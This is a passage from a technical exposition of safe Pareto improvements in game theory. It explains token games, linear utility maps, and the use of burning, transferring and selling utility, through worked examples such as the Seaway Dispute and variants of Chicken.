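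A player may not know which SPI it prefers. If one SPI mainly improves the war outcome and another mainly improves the other outcomes, the better choice depends on how likely war is, and the players turned to SPIs because they could not agree on that. They can use a criterion that does not depend on a forecast, such as maximizing the smallest gain of any player in any outcome, and compute the answer efficiently. This criterion cannot distinguish between SPIs in the Demand Game, because three of the four outcomes cannot be improved, so the smallest gain is always 0.

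### What safety costs

A player with a reliable forecast could ignore safety and look for the plan with the best average payoffs. To compare such plans with SPIs, Oesterheld and Conitzer first show that they need to consider only simple SPIs, which use a token copy of the original game. By their Lemma 13, any perfect-coordination SPI can be replaced with one of these that gives the same average payoffs after each default outcome.

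The proof constructs the simple SPI directly. For each default outcome a, let w(â), the payoff from its token copy â, be the average payoff that the first SPI would have given when a was the default. This average of feasible payoffs is itself feasible because C(G) is convex, and it is at least u(a) because each payoff in the average is. Calculating these averages requires probabilities, so players without them might use a more complicated SPI in practice, even though an equivalent simple one exists.

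The average payoffs available from SPIs are thus

Σ_a P(a) w(â), where each w(â) is in C(G) and w(â) ≥ u(a),

and P(a) is the probability of a by default. In Chicken's random equilibrium, each country in the Demand Game gets 3/4 on average. Replacing war with (t, 2 − t) raises this to (15 + t)/16 for Aliceland and (17 − t)/16 for Bobbesia. With t = 1 both get 1, as much as from an unconditional coin toss for the desert, so safety costs nothing.

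In this game, SPIs can match the total payoff of every Pareto improvement on the default but not every way of dividing it, although Oesterheld and Conitzer write that they can match every Pareto improvement. For example, one lottery gives Aliceland 3/4 and Bobbesia 5/4 on average, which leaves Aliceland no worse off and gives Bobbesia the whole gain. To match it, an SPI would have to replace war with payoffs of (−3, 5), which no lottery can produce. Any SPI that achieves the highest total gives each country at least 15/16 on average.

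Their Theorem 15 gives a general guarantee for two players. On a graph with Player 1's payoff on the horizontal axis and Player 2's on the vertical axis, the feasible set is a convex polygon, and the Pareto frontier is its upper right edge. One way to improve the default is to keep Player 1's payoff in every outcome and raise Player 2's until the outcome reaches the frontier, which moves the average straight up.

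How far it moves depends on the probabilities, but there is a minimum. Take Player 1's lowest and highest possible default payoffs, find the points of the frontier with those payoffs, and draw a straight line, L₁, between them. The frontier bulges outwards, so the new average is on L₁ or above it. Exchanging the players' roles gives a second line, L₃. Now take any plan that is better on average than the default but may be unsafe, and say that it lies beneath a line if some point on the line is at least as good for both players. The theorem distinguishes two cases:

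- If some feasible payoff pair is at least as good for both players as every possible default outcome, an SPI can match any plan beneath L₁, beneath L₃, or beneath the stretch of the frontier that is better for both than every default outcome. On that stretch, the players can simply agree on one fixed payoff pair.
- If there is no such pair, an SPI can match any plan that lies beneath both L₁ and L₃.

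SPIs can sometimes do better than this. In the full Demand Game, L₁ runs from (−3, 3.8) to (2, 0) and passes well below (1, 1), but the countries can still achieve (1, 1) safely.

### A game in which safety is expensive

Oesterheld and Conitzer use the following game to show that safety can have a real cost:

| | b | a | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **b** | 1, 1 | 0, 4 | 10, −100 |
| **a** | 4, 0 | −5, −5 | 10, −100 |
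| **c** | −100, 10 | −100, 10 | 3, 3 |

Both a and b strictly dominate c, so removing c leaves a version of Chicken. The players could agree always to play (c, c), which gives each of them 3. On average, both players do better under this agreement than by default if (a, b) and (b, a) each occur by default with probability p, where 0 < p ≤ 1/2.

No SPI gives average payoffs of (3, 3). The outcome (c, c) has a total payoff of 6 and every other outcome totals at most 4, so the players can average 3 each only if they get (3, 3) every time. But (4, 0) and (0, 4) are Pareto-optimal among the feasible lotteries, so an SPI must leave them unchanged. By Proposition 16, a game can have an outcome that is better for everyone than the average default even though no SPI gives those payoffs on average.

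The best the players can do safely is to replace (a, a) and (b, b) with (3, 3). Each player then gets

4p + 0p + 3(1 − 2p) = 3 − 2p,

so safety costs each of them 2p. If (a, b) and (b, a) each occur half the time, there is nothing left to improve. Each player gets 2 on average, with or without an SPI, and loses 1 compared with the unconditional agreement.

The loss is smaller if the players sometimes crash. In this game's random equilibrium, each plays a with probability 3/8, so p = 15/64 and the default is worth 5/8 to each. The SPI raises this to about 2.53, achieving four fifths of the possible gain.

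Whether the drawback is worth accepting depends on whether the players would accept the unsafe agreement. Suppose each plans to play a and is 90 per cent sure that the other will play b. Each expects 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 5 = 3.1 by default, so each will refuse an agreement that guarantees 3. With the SPI, each expects 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.9 and will accept. Both then choose the token for a, and the SPI gives them (3, 3), the same payoffs they refused.

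### Revealing the default

Tokens let the players act on what their representatives would have done without learning what that was. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld instead consider players who can prove which actions they would have taken by default. The players all reveal these actions and commit to a rule Ψ that turns the default outcome a into Ψ(a). In the Demand Game, the rule could turn (DM, DM) into (RM, RM) and leave every other outcome unchanged.

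This setting does not need Assumption 2, since nobody plays a second game. The players only need to check that Ψ never makes anyone worse off. A strict SPI exists exactly when some outcome of the reduced game is not Pareto-optimal among the permitted replacements. These replacements may be lotteries or single outcomes, and in both cases the players can decide in polynomial time whether a strict SPI exists. They can also efficiently find the rule with the highest total payoff under a given forecast.

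With lotteries, the existence condition is the same as for tokens if every outcome of the reduced game might occur. Sauerberg and Oesterheld note that the two settings allow the same SPIs, even though theirs permits fewer kinds of commitment. With tokens, players can have their representatives play any game they invent, but by Lemma 13 a copy of the original game is enough. The renegotiation programs of DiGiovanni and colleagues work out the default outcome before replacing it, so they can implement any rule that replaces outcomes with ones better for both players.

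If only Player 1 can reveal its default, it can translate its own action but not the whole outcome, and the other players will respond to the translation. In the robots' game, Player 1 could promise that its robot will work on whichever project it would have chosen by default, but without stealing. Robot 2 then has the same incentives as when Player 1 reassigned its robot's utilities, so it should give free access and choose the same project as before, and both players gain.

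This argument again needs an assumption about similar games. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the other players respond to a translated default as they would to the default itself, if their own payoffs match. Player 1's payoffs don't have to match, because its action is already settled.

Suppose Player 2 is indifferent between two actions, but the choice between them matters a great deal to Player 1. Player 2's payoffs then don't determine which of its actions in the new game corresponds to which in the original, and Player 1 might gain under one matching and lose under another. The change is safe only if it is an improvement under every matching, whereas for ordinary isomorphic games it is enough to check one.

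Deciding whether Player 1 has a promise of this kind is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even with two players. The difficulty is again finding a copy of one structure inside another. Sauerberg and Oesterheld explain that the problem may be even harder, because confirming that a proposed promise is safe requires ruling out every bad matching, and in general there may be no short proof of that. If the reduced game has no symmetries in the other players' payoffs, there is only one matching to check and the problem is in NP.

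### Carrying out the replacement

As under the DL–RL instructions, a commission that secretly followed its country's real payoffs would always demand the desert, here by choosing D̂. Each side therefore has to verify what the other's commission wants. The players can instead choose the tokens themselves, without reassigning utilities, but then they can no longer replace each outcome independently of the others.

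The second stage also has to be binding. After (D̂, D̂), both countries are supposed to play (RM, RM), but either would get 2 instead of 1 by invading while the other refrained. If the replacement is a lottery, they need a source of randomness that both can observe, and the loser has to accept the result.

Revealing a default is harder for most players. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give two examples where it is possible: a player who is known to copy some public figure's strategy, and one who is known to follow the recommendation of a forthcoming paper. These work because the player doesn't control the default. If Aliceland could report what it would have done, it would always report DM, for the same reason that a disloyal commission would always choose D̂. A player that picks which public figure to copy after hearing about the scheme could manipulate the default in a similar way.

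The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a version called simulated conflict. The parties bargain as they otherwise would, and if the talks fail, they simulate a war and honour its result. The Center names single combat as a historical precedent, though it sees important differences. A simulation could help settle which replacement to use, because the stronger side would win more often, as it would in a real war. But both sides would have to trust the simulation.

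All these arrangements assume that an outcome is worth the same however the players reach it. Oesterheld and Conitzer warn that this may fail in Chicken itself. Usually, the driver who goes straight wins the admiration of friends for accepting a grave risk. If everyone knows that a token has replaced the crash, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves has risked nothing. Suppose winning this way is worth only 1 instead of 2. The driver who would have won without the change is then worse off, so the change is not safe, even though it replaces only the crash.

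## Which games admit an improvement when the players play for tokens themselves

With Oesterheld and Conitzer's tokens, the countries can replace a war with a peaceful outcome because their commissions still value that outcome as if it were a war. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld keep the tokens but drop the reassigned utilities, because it is hard to check what a representative or a person is trying to maximise. The players themselves choose the tokens, and they judge each outcome by its actual value to them.

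### Promises that others can check

A commitment is ex post verifiable if the other players or an outside observer can tell from watching the game whether a player kept it. A promise not to send the navy is verifiable in this sense, as is any other disarmament, but a promise that one's admiral will regard a draw as a defeat is not. Sauerberg and Oesterheld argue that outside enforcement needs something close to this property.

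Players can easily check which tokens the others chose. Each player writes a token on a piece of paper, and they all turn their papers over together. Players who are far apart can use a cryptographic scheme that fixes every choice before revealing any.

Lotteries need more care, because an observer who sees one action cannot tell whether the player drew it at random. The players use a public draw, such as a coin toss. They can also each submit a 0 or a 1 without seeing the other's choice, and count a match as heads. If either player chooses at random, the toss is fair whatever the other does. Everyone then knows from the draw which action each player has to take.

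### A straight line for each player

A plain token game consists of a set T of token outcomes and a rule Ψ that assigns to each of them a lottery over the outcomes of the original game. The players' payoffs are

u(t) = u(Ψ(t)),

where the right-hand side is the average payoff from the lottery. There is no second set of utilities, so the token game has to match the reduced game in the players' true payoffs. For each player i there must be numbers m_i > 0 and b_i such that a default payoff of v_i becomes

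M_i(v_i) = m_i v_i + b_i.

This utility map is a rising straight line. The token game is an SPI if the map never lowers a payoff that might occur by default, raises at least one, and assigns only payoffs that some lottery can produce. Conversely, the players can turn any map that meets these conditions into a token game by making a token copy of the reduced game.

The players therefore cannot improve one bad outcome and leave the rest unchanged. Suppose Aliceland and Bobbesia raise only the expected payoff of war, from −3 to −1 each, by replacing war with a coin toss between war and (RM, RM). By default, a country demands the desert if it thinks the other will refrain with a probability above 3/4. With the coin toss, it demands if that probability is above 1/2. If both countries think the probability is 0.6, they would have refrained by default and got 1 each, but in the token game both demand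 and get −1 each.

A simple SPI does not need a straight line, because the players just agree on one payoff profile without relying on Assumption 2.

### The Seaway Dispute

Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate plain tokens with the two countries that dispute a sea passage opened by melting ice. Each country claims either the full seaway (F), including the part in the other's territory, or only the disputed part (P). It makes the claim with its navy (N) or by announcement (A).

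| | PA | PN | FA | FN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PA** | 2, 2 | 0, 5 | 10, −10 | 10, −10 |
| **PN** | 5, 0 | −10, −10 | 10, −10 | 10, −10 |
| **FA** | −10, 10 | −10, 10 | 2, 2 | −1, 8 |
| **FN** | −10, 10 | −10, 10 | 8, −1 | −50, −50 |

If only one country claims the full seaway, it provokes international outrage and gets −10. PA strictly dominates both FA and FN, so by default both countries claim only the disputed part. The four remaining cells, at the top left, form a game of Chicken.

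The countries can improve on it with the map v ↦ 0.6v + 2:

| Default outcome | Default payoffs | Token payoffs | Lottery that produces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| (PA, PA) | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | 1/5 (PA, PA), 2/5 (FN, FA), 2/5 (FA, FN) |
| (PA, PN) | 0, 5 | 2, 5 | 1/3 (FN, FA), 2/3 (FA, FN) |
| (PN, PA) | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | 2/3 (FN, FA), 1/3 (FA, FN) |
| (PN, PN) | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | 1/2 (PA, PA), 1/2 (PN, PN) |

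The gains in the first three rows come from (FN, FA) and (FA, FN), where one country's navy wins the full seaway. The countries would never reach these outcomes by default. Each has a total payoff of 7, compared with at most 5 in the default game, because controlling a larger stretch is worth disproportionately more.

The May 2025 workshop version by Sauerberg and Oesterheld contains two mistakes in this example. It gives the worst token payoff as −5.5 and uses a lottery that produces that value, but the correct value is 0.6 × (−10) + 2 = −4. This error breaks the isomorphism. By default, a country sends its navy if it is more than about 77 per cent sure that the other will not, but with a worst payoff of −5.5 it would have to be about 81 per cent sure. The workshop version also states that PN strictly dominates FN, but the dominance is only weak because both earn −10 against PN. The reduction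 still holds because PA strictly dominates FN. The 2026 AAAI version corrects both mistakes. It also changes the payoffs of (FN, FN) from −100 to −50, which does not affect the argument.

Other maps would work too. If both countries use the same map and it shares out the full 7 when only one of them sends its navy, then b = 3.5 − 2.5m and a default payoff of v becomes

3.5 + m(v − 2.5),

where m can be anything from 0.6 to 1.08. The published map is the flattest of these. Because the map is a straight line, the same formula converts a country's expected default payoff into its expected token payoff. A country that expects more than 2.5 therefore wants the steepest map, and one that expects less wants the flattest. If both countries are sure of getting 5, both will favour m = 1.08, which promises them 6.2. Both will then choose the token for PN and get −10, exactly as in the war they would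 have had anyway. With the published map they would get −4.

Even the published map relies on a strong commitment. If both countries choose the token for PN, they must toss a coin that may send them to war, although both would rather settle for (PA, PA). A court that acts only on complaints would not enforce this, because neither side would complain. If the countries expect to call off the war, the token for PN is never worse for a country than the token for PA, so the token game no longer resembles the original dispute. The map therefore needs a third party with a reason to enforce the coin toss.

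### Payoffs that cannot move

For two players, Sauerberg and Oesterheld's Theorem 4.3 settles which games allow such a map. Let V be the set of payoff pairs in the reduced game, and R the set of average payoff pairs that lotteries over the full game's outcomes can produce. Let V* contain the pairs in V that are Pareto-optimal in R. If V contains only one pair, an SPI exists exactly when that pair is not Pareto-optimal. Otherwise, whether a plain token game can be an isomorphism SPI depends on V*:

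| Pairs in V* | Position of v*, if it is the only pair | Does an SPI exist? |
|---|---|---|
| None | | Yes |
| One | For each player, v* gives that player's highest or lowest payoff in V | Yes |
| One | This is true of only one player, i | Only if, for every v in V with v_i ≠ v*_i, R contains a pair that gives i more than v_i and the other player exactly as much as v does |
| One | This is true of neither player | No |
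| Two or more | | No |

The negative answers follow from fixed points. A safe map has to leave every Pareto-optimal default pair where it is. Suppose that this fixes player i's payoff x. Then m_i x + b_i = x, and player i's gain at any other default payoff v_i is

M_i(v_i) − v_i = (m_i − 1)(v_i − x).

This gain can never be negative. If player i has a second fixed payoff, the gain there is zero, so m_i = 1 and the map changes nothing for that player. The same happens if player i has default payoffs both above and below x, since the ones above require m_i ≥ 1 and the ones below require m_i ≤ 1. So m_i can differ from 1 only if x is the player's highest or lowest default payoff. If x is the highest, m_i < 1 raises every payoff below it, and if x is the lowest, m_i > 1 raises every payoff above it.

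In a two-player game, two different Pareto-optimal payoff pairs differ in both players' payoffs, because otherwise one pair would be a Pareto improvement on the other. Each player then has two fixed payoffs, so no payoffs can change. With three players, two different Pareto-optimal payoff profiles can give one player the same payoff, so this argument does not carry over directly.

When V* is empty, the players can move every default pair a small fraction of the way towards the point that combines each player's highest feasible payoff. That point is usually infeasible, but a small enough step towards it is feasible. If v* is the best default pair for both players, they can move every default pair towards v* instead.

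Suppose instead that v* is best for player i and worst for player j. Then the map keeps j's payoffs the same and moves i's towards v*_i. This is feasible because, for any other default pair v, some feasible pair p is better than v. If p gives j the same payoff as v, it must give i more. If p gives j more, a suitable lottery between p and v* gives j exactly the same as v and gives i more. If v* is best for i but in the middle for j, only this kind of map could work, but it may not be feasible. Some default pairs may allow i to gain only if j gains too, and the ability to burn utility would help in those cases.

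In the Seaway Dispute, none of the four default pairs is Pareto-optimal, so an SPI exists. If (PN, PA) were worth 6 and 1 instead of 5 and 0, it would total 7 and be Pareto-optimal. It would give the first country its highest default payoff, but the second country's payoff of 1 would lie between its lowest and highest. The second country's payoffs therefore could not change, while the first country's could move up to a third of the way towards 6. At that limit, war would be worth about −4.7 to the first country and still −10 to the second. If (PA, PN) were also worth 1 and 6, there would be two Pareto-optimal pairs and no SPI.

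In the two-action Demand Game, (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) are all Pareto-optimal. Payoffs of 0, 1 and 2 are therefore fixed for each country, so each country's map has to be the identity and war has to stay at −3. The game therefore has no plain token SPI. The full Demand Game, which adds the unarmed actions, has none either, because the same three pairs remain Pareto-optimal.

Plain tokens also add nothing when dominance eliminates no actions, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld observe in their later paper. For two players, this follows from the theorem. The lotteries can then mix only outcomes that might occur by default. Either at least two of the default pairs are Pareto-optimal, and no improvement is possible, or one pair is best for both players, and they can agree on it without tokens.

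### Searching for a map

For any number of players, a linear program can decide in polynomial time whether a suitable map exists. The program chooses m_i and b_i for each player and, for each default payoff profile v, a probability p_a^v for every outcome a of the full game. It has to

maximize Σ_v Σ_i (m_i v_i + b_i − v_i)

subject to the following constraints:

- Σ_a p_a^v u_i(a) = m_i v_i + b_i, so that the lottery for v produces the new payoffs;
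- m_i v_i + b_i ≥ v_i, so that nobody loses;
- m_i ≥ 0;
- p_a^v ≥ 0 and Σ_a p_a^v = 1.

An isomorphism SPI exists exactly when the maximum is positive. The program allows m_i = 0, which gives a flat line and would make player i indifferent between all tokens. Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this by averaging the solution with the identity map. The averaged line has a positive slope, still improves on the default, and is feasible because mixtures of feasible payoffs are feasible.

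A similar program can maximize any weighted sum of the players' expected payoffs, even if the players' forecasts differ. However, there may be no best map. Suppose one default outcome is worth 8 to both players and every other outcome is worth less. Moving all payoffs closer to 8 is always better, but moving them all the way makes the line flat, which is not allowed. The program then finds the limit and a sequence of maps that approach it.

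### Tokens that stand for a single outcome

The players may prefer each token outcome to stand for one outcome of the original game, so that they get the token payoffs exactly and don't have to judge a lottery by its average. But far fewer maps meet this requirement. In the Seaway Dispute, (5, 0) is the only outcome worth at least 5 to the first country and at least 0 to the second, so it must map to itself, and so must (0, 5). Each country then has two fixed payoffs, and no improvement is possible.

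Sauerberg and Oesterheld's algorithm for finding these maps uses the fact that two points determine a line. With n players, at most n + 1 default payoff profiles are needed to include two different payoffs for every player whose payoff varies. The algorithm tries every way of assigning outcomes of the full game to these profiles. Each assignment fixes the lines, and the algorithm checks whether they send the remaining default profiles to payoffs in the table without making anyone worse off. If the full game has |A| outcomes, there are at most |A|^(n+1) assignments, or 4,096 for two players and 16 outcomes.

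For any fixed number of players, the search for an SPI with tokens takes polynomial time. The search is NP-complete when the SPI uses the players' own strategies. Tokens make it easier because they can stand for outcomes from anywhere in the table, and only the payoffs have to fit. The algorithm also lists every valid map, so the players can choose the best one by any standard they can compute quickly, such as the product of their gains.

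If the number of players is not fixed, the running time is quasipolynomial, |A|^O(log |A|), which grows slightly faster than any polynomial. This bound relies on the payoff table having at least 2^n outcomes, which it does when each of n players has two or more actions. The underlying problem is harder, as it is NP-complete to decide whether a suitable map exists given a list of default payoff profiles and a list of possible replacements.

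The proof encodes the problem of colouring the points of a graph with three colours so that no edge joins two points of the same colour. There is one player for each point, and at least five points. For every pair of players, one default profile gives those two players 1 and everyone else 0. Its replacements give each of the two players 1, 2 or 3, which stand for the colours, and everyone else 0.5. If an edge joins the two players' points, the list omits replacements that give them equal numbers. Any improvement must send 0 to 0.5 for every player, so a player's line depends only on whether it sends 1 to 1, 2 or 3. The lines fit all the profiles exactly when these numbers form a valid colouring.

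Sauerberg and Oesterheld also construct actual games with these payoffs, in which only about n² of the outcomes have any non-zero payoffs. Finding single-outcome token SPIs is therefore NP-complete when a game's description lists only its non-zero payoffs.

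## What burning, transferring and selling utility adds

In a plain token game, each token outcome must have the same payoffs as some lottery over the original outcomes. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let players destroy some of their own utility, pay each other, or sell an outsider a claim on part of their payoffs. The players still choose tokens for themselves and judge them by their true payoffs, so each player's utility map must still be a rising straight line, but it can now reach payoffs that no lottery produces.

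### Burning utility

A player burns utility by giving up part of its own payoff without anyone else receiving it, for instance by destroying money. *Mixed Equilibrium* (Souza and Rêgo, 2012) studies when this is rational in two-player games with two actions each. If both players randomize in equilibrium, a player who lowers one of its own payoffs changes how often its opponent chooses each action, and can end up better off on average. That argument relies on predicting how the game will be played. In a token game, burning is instead used to keep a player's incentives the same as they were by default.

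Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example is the Hawk-Dove-Crazy game. Each player can choose Hawk, Dove or Crazy. Hawk beats Dove, Dove beats Crazy, and Crazy beats Hawk. Player 1 can also choose Superdove, and Player 2 can choose Refrain. Superdove and Refrain together give each player 5, but if Player 2 does anything else against Superdove, Player 1 gets −2 and Player 2 gets 12. Refrain is strictly dominated, and Superdove is too once Refrain is removed, so by default the players choose among the other three actions.

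The token game leaves Player 2's payoffs alone and moves each of Player 1's halfway to 6, so that v becomes 0.5v + 3. Three of the default outcomes show how it works:

| Default payoffs | Token payoffs | What the players do |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 2 | 6, 2 | Play (Hawk, Dove) |
| 2, 6 | 4, 6 | Play (Superdove, Refrain) with probability 6/7 and (Superdove, Hawk) with probability 1/7 |
| 4, 0 | 5, 0 | Play (Superdove, Refrain), after which Player 2 burns 5 |

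The pair (6, 2) is Pareto-optimal, so by the fixed-point argument for plain tokens neither of its payoffs can change. Player 1 never gets more than 6 by default, so its payoffs below 6 can still rise. Player 2 sometimes gets more than 2 and sometimes less, so none of its payoffs can change.

This causes trouble at (4, 0), where Player 1's payoff has to rise and Player 2's has to stay at 0. Every lottery that gives Player 1 more than 4 also gives Player 2 more than 0. A coin toss between (4, 0) and (6, 2), for example, is worth 5 to Player 1 and 1 to Player 2. If Player 2 kept that 1, the token leading to it would be more attractive than the matching action in the default game, and Player 2 might choose differently. Player 2 therefore has to burn the excess. (The coin toss would do as well as the published arrangement here, and Player 2 would burn only 1 instead of 5.)

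Theorem 1 settles which two-player games allow an isomorphism SPI with burning. One exists exactly when either

- no default outcome is Pareto-optimal in the full game; or
- exactly one default payoff pair is Pareto-optimal, it gives some player that player's highest default payoff, and that player has at least one other default payoff.

Plain tokens already work in the first case. In the second, suppose the Pareto-optimal pair v* is best for Player 1. The players move Player 1's payoffs a small fraction of the way towards v*_1 and keep Player 2's the same. Any other default pair v is worse than some feasible pair. If some feasible pair is at least as good as v for both players and gives Player 1 more, a lottery between v and that pair, with a little weight on the latter, raises Player 1's payoff without lowering Player 2's, and Player 2 burns any surplus. If no such pair exists, v gives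 Player 1 the most it can get in the game, which must be v*_1, so the map doesn't change Player 1's payoff.

Burning thus removes the extra feasibility condition that plain tokens face when the Pareto-optimal pair is extreme for only one player. This is also the only case in which burning creates an SPI when plain tokens allow none. The other player then has default payoffs both above and below a fixed payoff, so its map must be the identity. It follows that if a two-player game has no plain token SPI, burning can make only one player better off (Corollary 1).

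In Hawk-Dove-Crazy, then, the agreement requires Player 2 to burn part of its payoff for Player 1's benefit. Player 2 never does worse than it would by default, but it has no reason of its own to sign the agreement or to burn the payoff when the time comes.

A linear program can find these SPIs in polynomial time for any number of players (Theorem 2). It differs from the program for plain tokens only in that the lottery for each default profile v must give every player at least m_i v_i + b_i, rather than exactly that much. The players can also use it to maximize the smallest gain that any of them makes in any outcome, or the smallest expected gain under their various forecasts.

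### Paying each other

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004), in *K-Implementation*, consider an outsider who cannot change the rules of a game but can offer the players money for particular outcomes. The outsider assumes only that the players avoid dominated actions, and may not have to pay much, because an offer can influence play even if it never has to be paid. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's players instead use payments to make every outcome better without changing their strategic problem.

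If players can transfer utility to each other, they can redivide an outcome's total payoff, so its original division doesn't matter. They can produce any payoff profile whose total lies between the lowest and highest totals in the game. Burning adds nothing useful, because a profile with a total below the lowest would leave somebody worse off than by default.

In Chicken with Concede, Player 2 has an additional action that gives Player 1 a payoff of 8:

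| | Dare | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Swerve strictly dominates Concede, so Player 2 never concedes by default. But conceding produces a total of 8, while no default outcome has a total above 6. The players can use the difference to turn every default payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5:

| Default outcome | Default payoffs | Token payoffs | What the players do |
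|---|---|---|---|
| (Dare, Dare) | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | (Dare, Dare) with probability 5/12, otherwise (Swerve, Swerve) |
| (Dare, Swerve) | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | (Dare, Concede), and Player 1 pays 3 |
| (Swerve, Dare) | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | (Dare, Concede), and Player 1 pays 5 |
| (Swerve, Swerve) | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | (Dare, Concede), and Player 1 pays 4 |

No payoff falls, and both players gain in at least two of the four rows.

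Without payments they could do much less. The pair (1, 5) is Pareto-optimal among the lotteries, and 1 lies between Player 1's lowest and highest default payoffs, so Player 1's payoffs could not change. Plain tokens would achieve nothing, because the only outcome that gives Player 1 as little as −9 is a crash, which also gives Player 2 −9. With burning, Player 2's payoffs could move at most 2/7 of the way towards 5. At that limit, a crash would give Player 2 −5 and Player 1 still −9.

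The published map is one of many. A simpler one adds 1 to each player's payoff in every outcome, which is feasible because every default total is at least 2 below the maximum. The players could instead add 2 to Player 1's payoffs and nothing to Player 2's, or the reverse, so payments also introduce a new choice for them to bargain over.

### An improvement without dominated actions

Chicken with Concede draws its surplus from an action that nobody would take by default. Asymmetric Chicken has no such action:

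| | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 6, 1 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Neither action dominates the other, so the reduced game is the whole game. Plain tokens, burning and utility-function SPIs all fail here. With payments, however, the players can turn Player 1's payoffs into 0.8v + 1.2 and leave Player 2's unchanged:

| | Token Dare | Token Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Token Dare** | −6, −9 | 6, 1 |
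| **Token Swerve** | 2, 5 | 3.6, 3 |

The surplus arises because Player 1 values winning slightly more than Player 2 does. The players' total utility is 7 under (Dare, Swerve) and 6 under (Swerve, Dare). If Player 2 wins according to the tokens, the players let Player 1 win instead, and Player 1 transfers 4 to Player 2, leaving Player 1 with 2 and Player 2 with 5.

To produce a token clash's payoffs of −6 and −9, the players could crash with probability 7/8 and otherwise both swerve, with Player 2 transferring 1.5 to Player 1 in either case. Or they could avoid the crash and burn the equivalent amount of utility. Either way, they have to carry out something that both would prefer to call off, as in the Seaway Dispute.

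Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that no other isomorphism SPI with payments gives either player more in any outcome of this game. (Dare, Swerve) has the highest total, so its payoffs are fixed at 6 and 1. Since 1 is an intermediate payoff for Player 2, that player's map is the identity. At (Swerve, Dare), the total can rise only from 6 to 7, so Player 1's payoff of 1 can rise to 2 at most. The linear map for Player 1 that keeps 6 at 6 and raises 1 to 2 is 0.8v + 1.2.

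### When payments are enough

Theorem 3 gives the general condition, for any number of players. Let W be the highest total payoff of any outcome in the full game. If no default outcome has a total of W, an isomorphism SPI with payments exists. If some do, one exists exactly when there is a player i such that

- player i gets the same payoff, v*_i, in every default outcome with a total of W;
- v*_i is the highest or the lowest of player i's default payoffs;
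- player i has at least one other default payoff.

If every default total is below W, the players can add d/n to each of the n players' payoffs, where d is the smallest shortfall. If some default outcome already reaches W, no player's payoff there can rise without another's falling, so all its payoffs are fixed. The map of any player who fails one of the first two conditions must then be the identity, by the same argument as for plain tokens.

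If player i meets the conditions, the players leave everyone else's payoffs alone and stretch or compress player i's around v*_i. Every default outcome in which i gets something other than v*_i has some shortfall d_v from W, which goes to player i. The payoffs can therefore move by the fraction

ε = min over v of d_v / |v*_i − v_i|,

towards v*_i if it is player i's highest payoff and away from it if it is the lowest. In Asymmetric Chicken, v*_1 is 6. The three ratios are 1/5 for (Swerve, Dare), 1/3 for (Swerve, Swerve) and 25/15 for the crash. The smallest is 1/5, which gives the slope of 0.8.

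The players may also be able to settle on one fixed profile. By Lemma 1, this is a simple SPI if the players' highest default payoffs sum to at most W, or to strictly less than W when there is only one default profile. In Chicken with Concede the sum is 10, which exceeds the W of 8, so the players need the token game.

A computer can find the best isomorphism SPI with a shorter program than before (Theorem 4). The objective and the constraints on each player's line are the same as for plain tokens, but a single limit replaces all the constraints on lotteries:

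Σ_i (m_i v_i + b_i) ≤ W for every default profile v.

The only variables are the slope and intercept of each player's line, because any profile that meets this limit is feasible.

Payments do not help Aliceland and Bobbesia. In the Demand Game, W is 2, and all three armed outcomes without war reach it. Each country gets 0, 1 or 2 in these outcomes, so neither country meets the first condition.

### Selling the waste

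When the tokens match a wasteful default outcome, the players could always play the outcome with the highest total utility instead and have some left over. They can't keep this surplus, because that would change the game. So far they have had to burn it or not produce it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's third extension lets them sell it in advance.

Before they play, the players create a security, a tradable claim to future payments. Let a* be an outcome with the highest total, W, and write SW(a) for the total payoff of outcome a. If the tokens match a, the players

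1. play a*;
2. pay the holder of the security W − SW(a);
3. pay each other whatever leaves each player i with u_i(a).

The players sell the security to an outside bettor for a price x and split the proceeds equally, so each payoff u_i(a) becomes u_i(a) + x/n. Adding a constant does not change anyone's incentives, so the token game is isomorphic to the original, and it is an SPI whenever x is positive.

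Symmetric Chicken is Asymmetric Chicken with the 6 lowered to 5. The players' payoffs sum to 6 in three outcomes and to −18 in the crash. No isomorphism SPI with payments exists, for the same reason as in the Demand Game. But the players can sell a security that pays 6 − (−18) = 24 if both choose the token for Dare, and nothing otherwise. If they do both choose it, they both swerve, for a payoff of 3 each, and each pays the holder 12. Each player ends up with −9, the same as in a crash.

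Suppose the bettor expects the equilibrium in which both players randomize. Each then dares with probability 1/6, so a clash has probability 1/36 and the security is worth 24 × 1/36 = 2/3. If the bettor pays this price, the players' expected total rises from 16/3 to 6, the highest total in the game.

The same scheme works in the Demand Game. The security would pay 2 − (−6) = 8 after a clash, so with a clash probability of 1/16 it would be worth 1/2. Each country would gain 1/4 in every case, which raises its average payoff from 3/4 to 1. The DL–RL instructions give the same average, but this scheme doesn't require anyone to reassign a commission's utilities or prove what the commission would have done by default.

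Two theorems generalize these examples. Theorem 5 assumes a bettor who considers exactly the outcomes of the reduced game possible and will pay something for any security with a positive expected value. An SPI then exists unless all default outcomes have the same total and no outcome of the full game has a higher one. In Theorem 6, the bettor pays the security's full expected value under some forecast D, and that value is positive. The players' expected total under D is then W, because they always play an outcome with total W and the expected payments to and from the bettor cancel out. Competition could produce such a price, for example in a second-price auction among bettors with the same forecast, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

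If the bettor pays less, or has a poor forecast, the players still gain x/n each. The bettor takes an ordinary gamble, with no guaranteed gain. It pays the players a fixed sum at the start, and they pay out if things go badly. Sauerberg and Oesterheld do not regard this as a problem, because an outsider with no stake in the dispute has no strategic reason to misstate its forecast.

### Keeping the sale from changing the game

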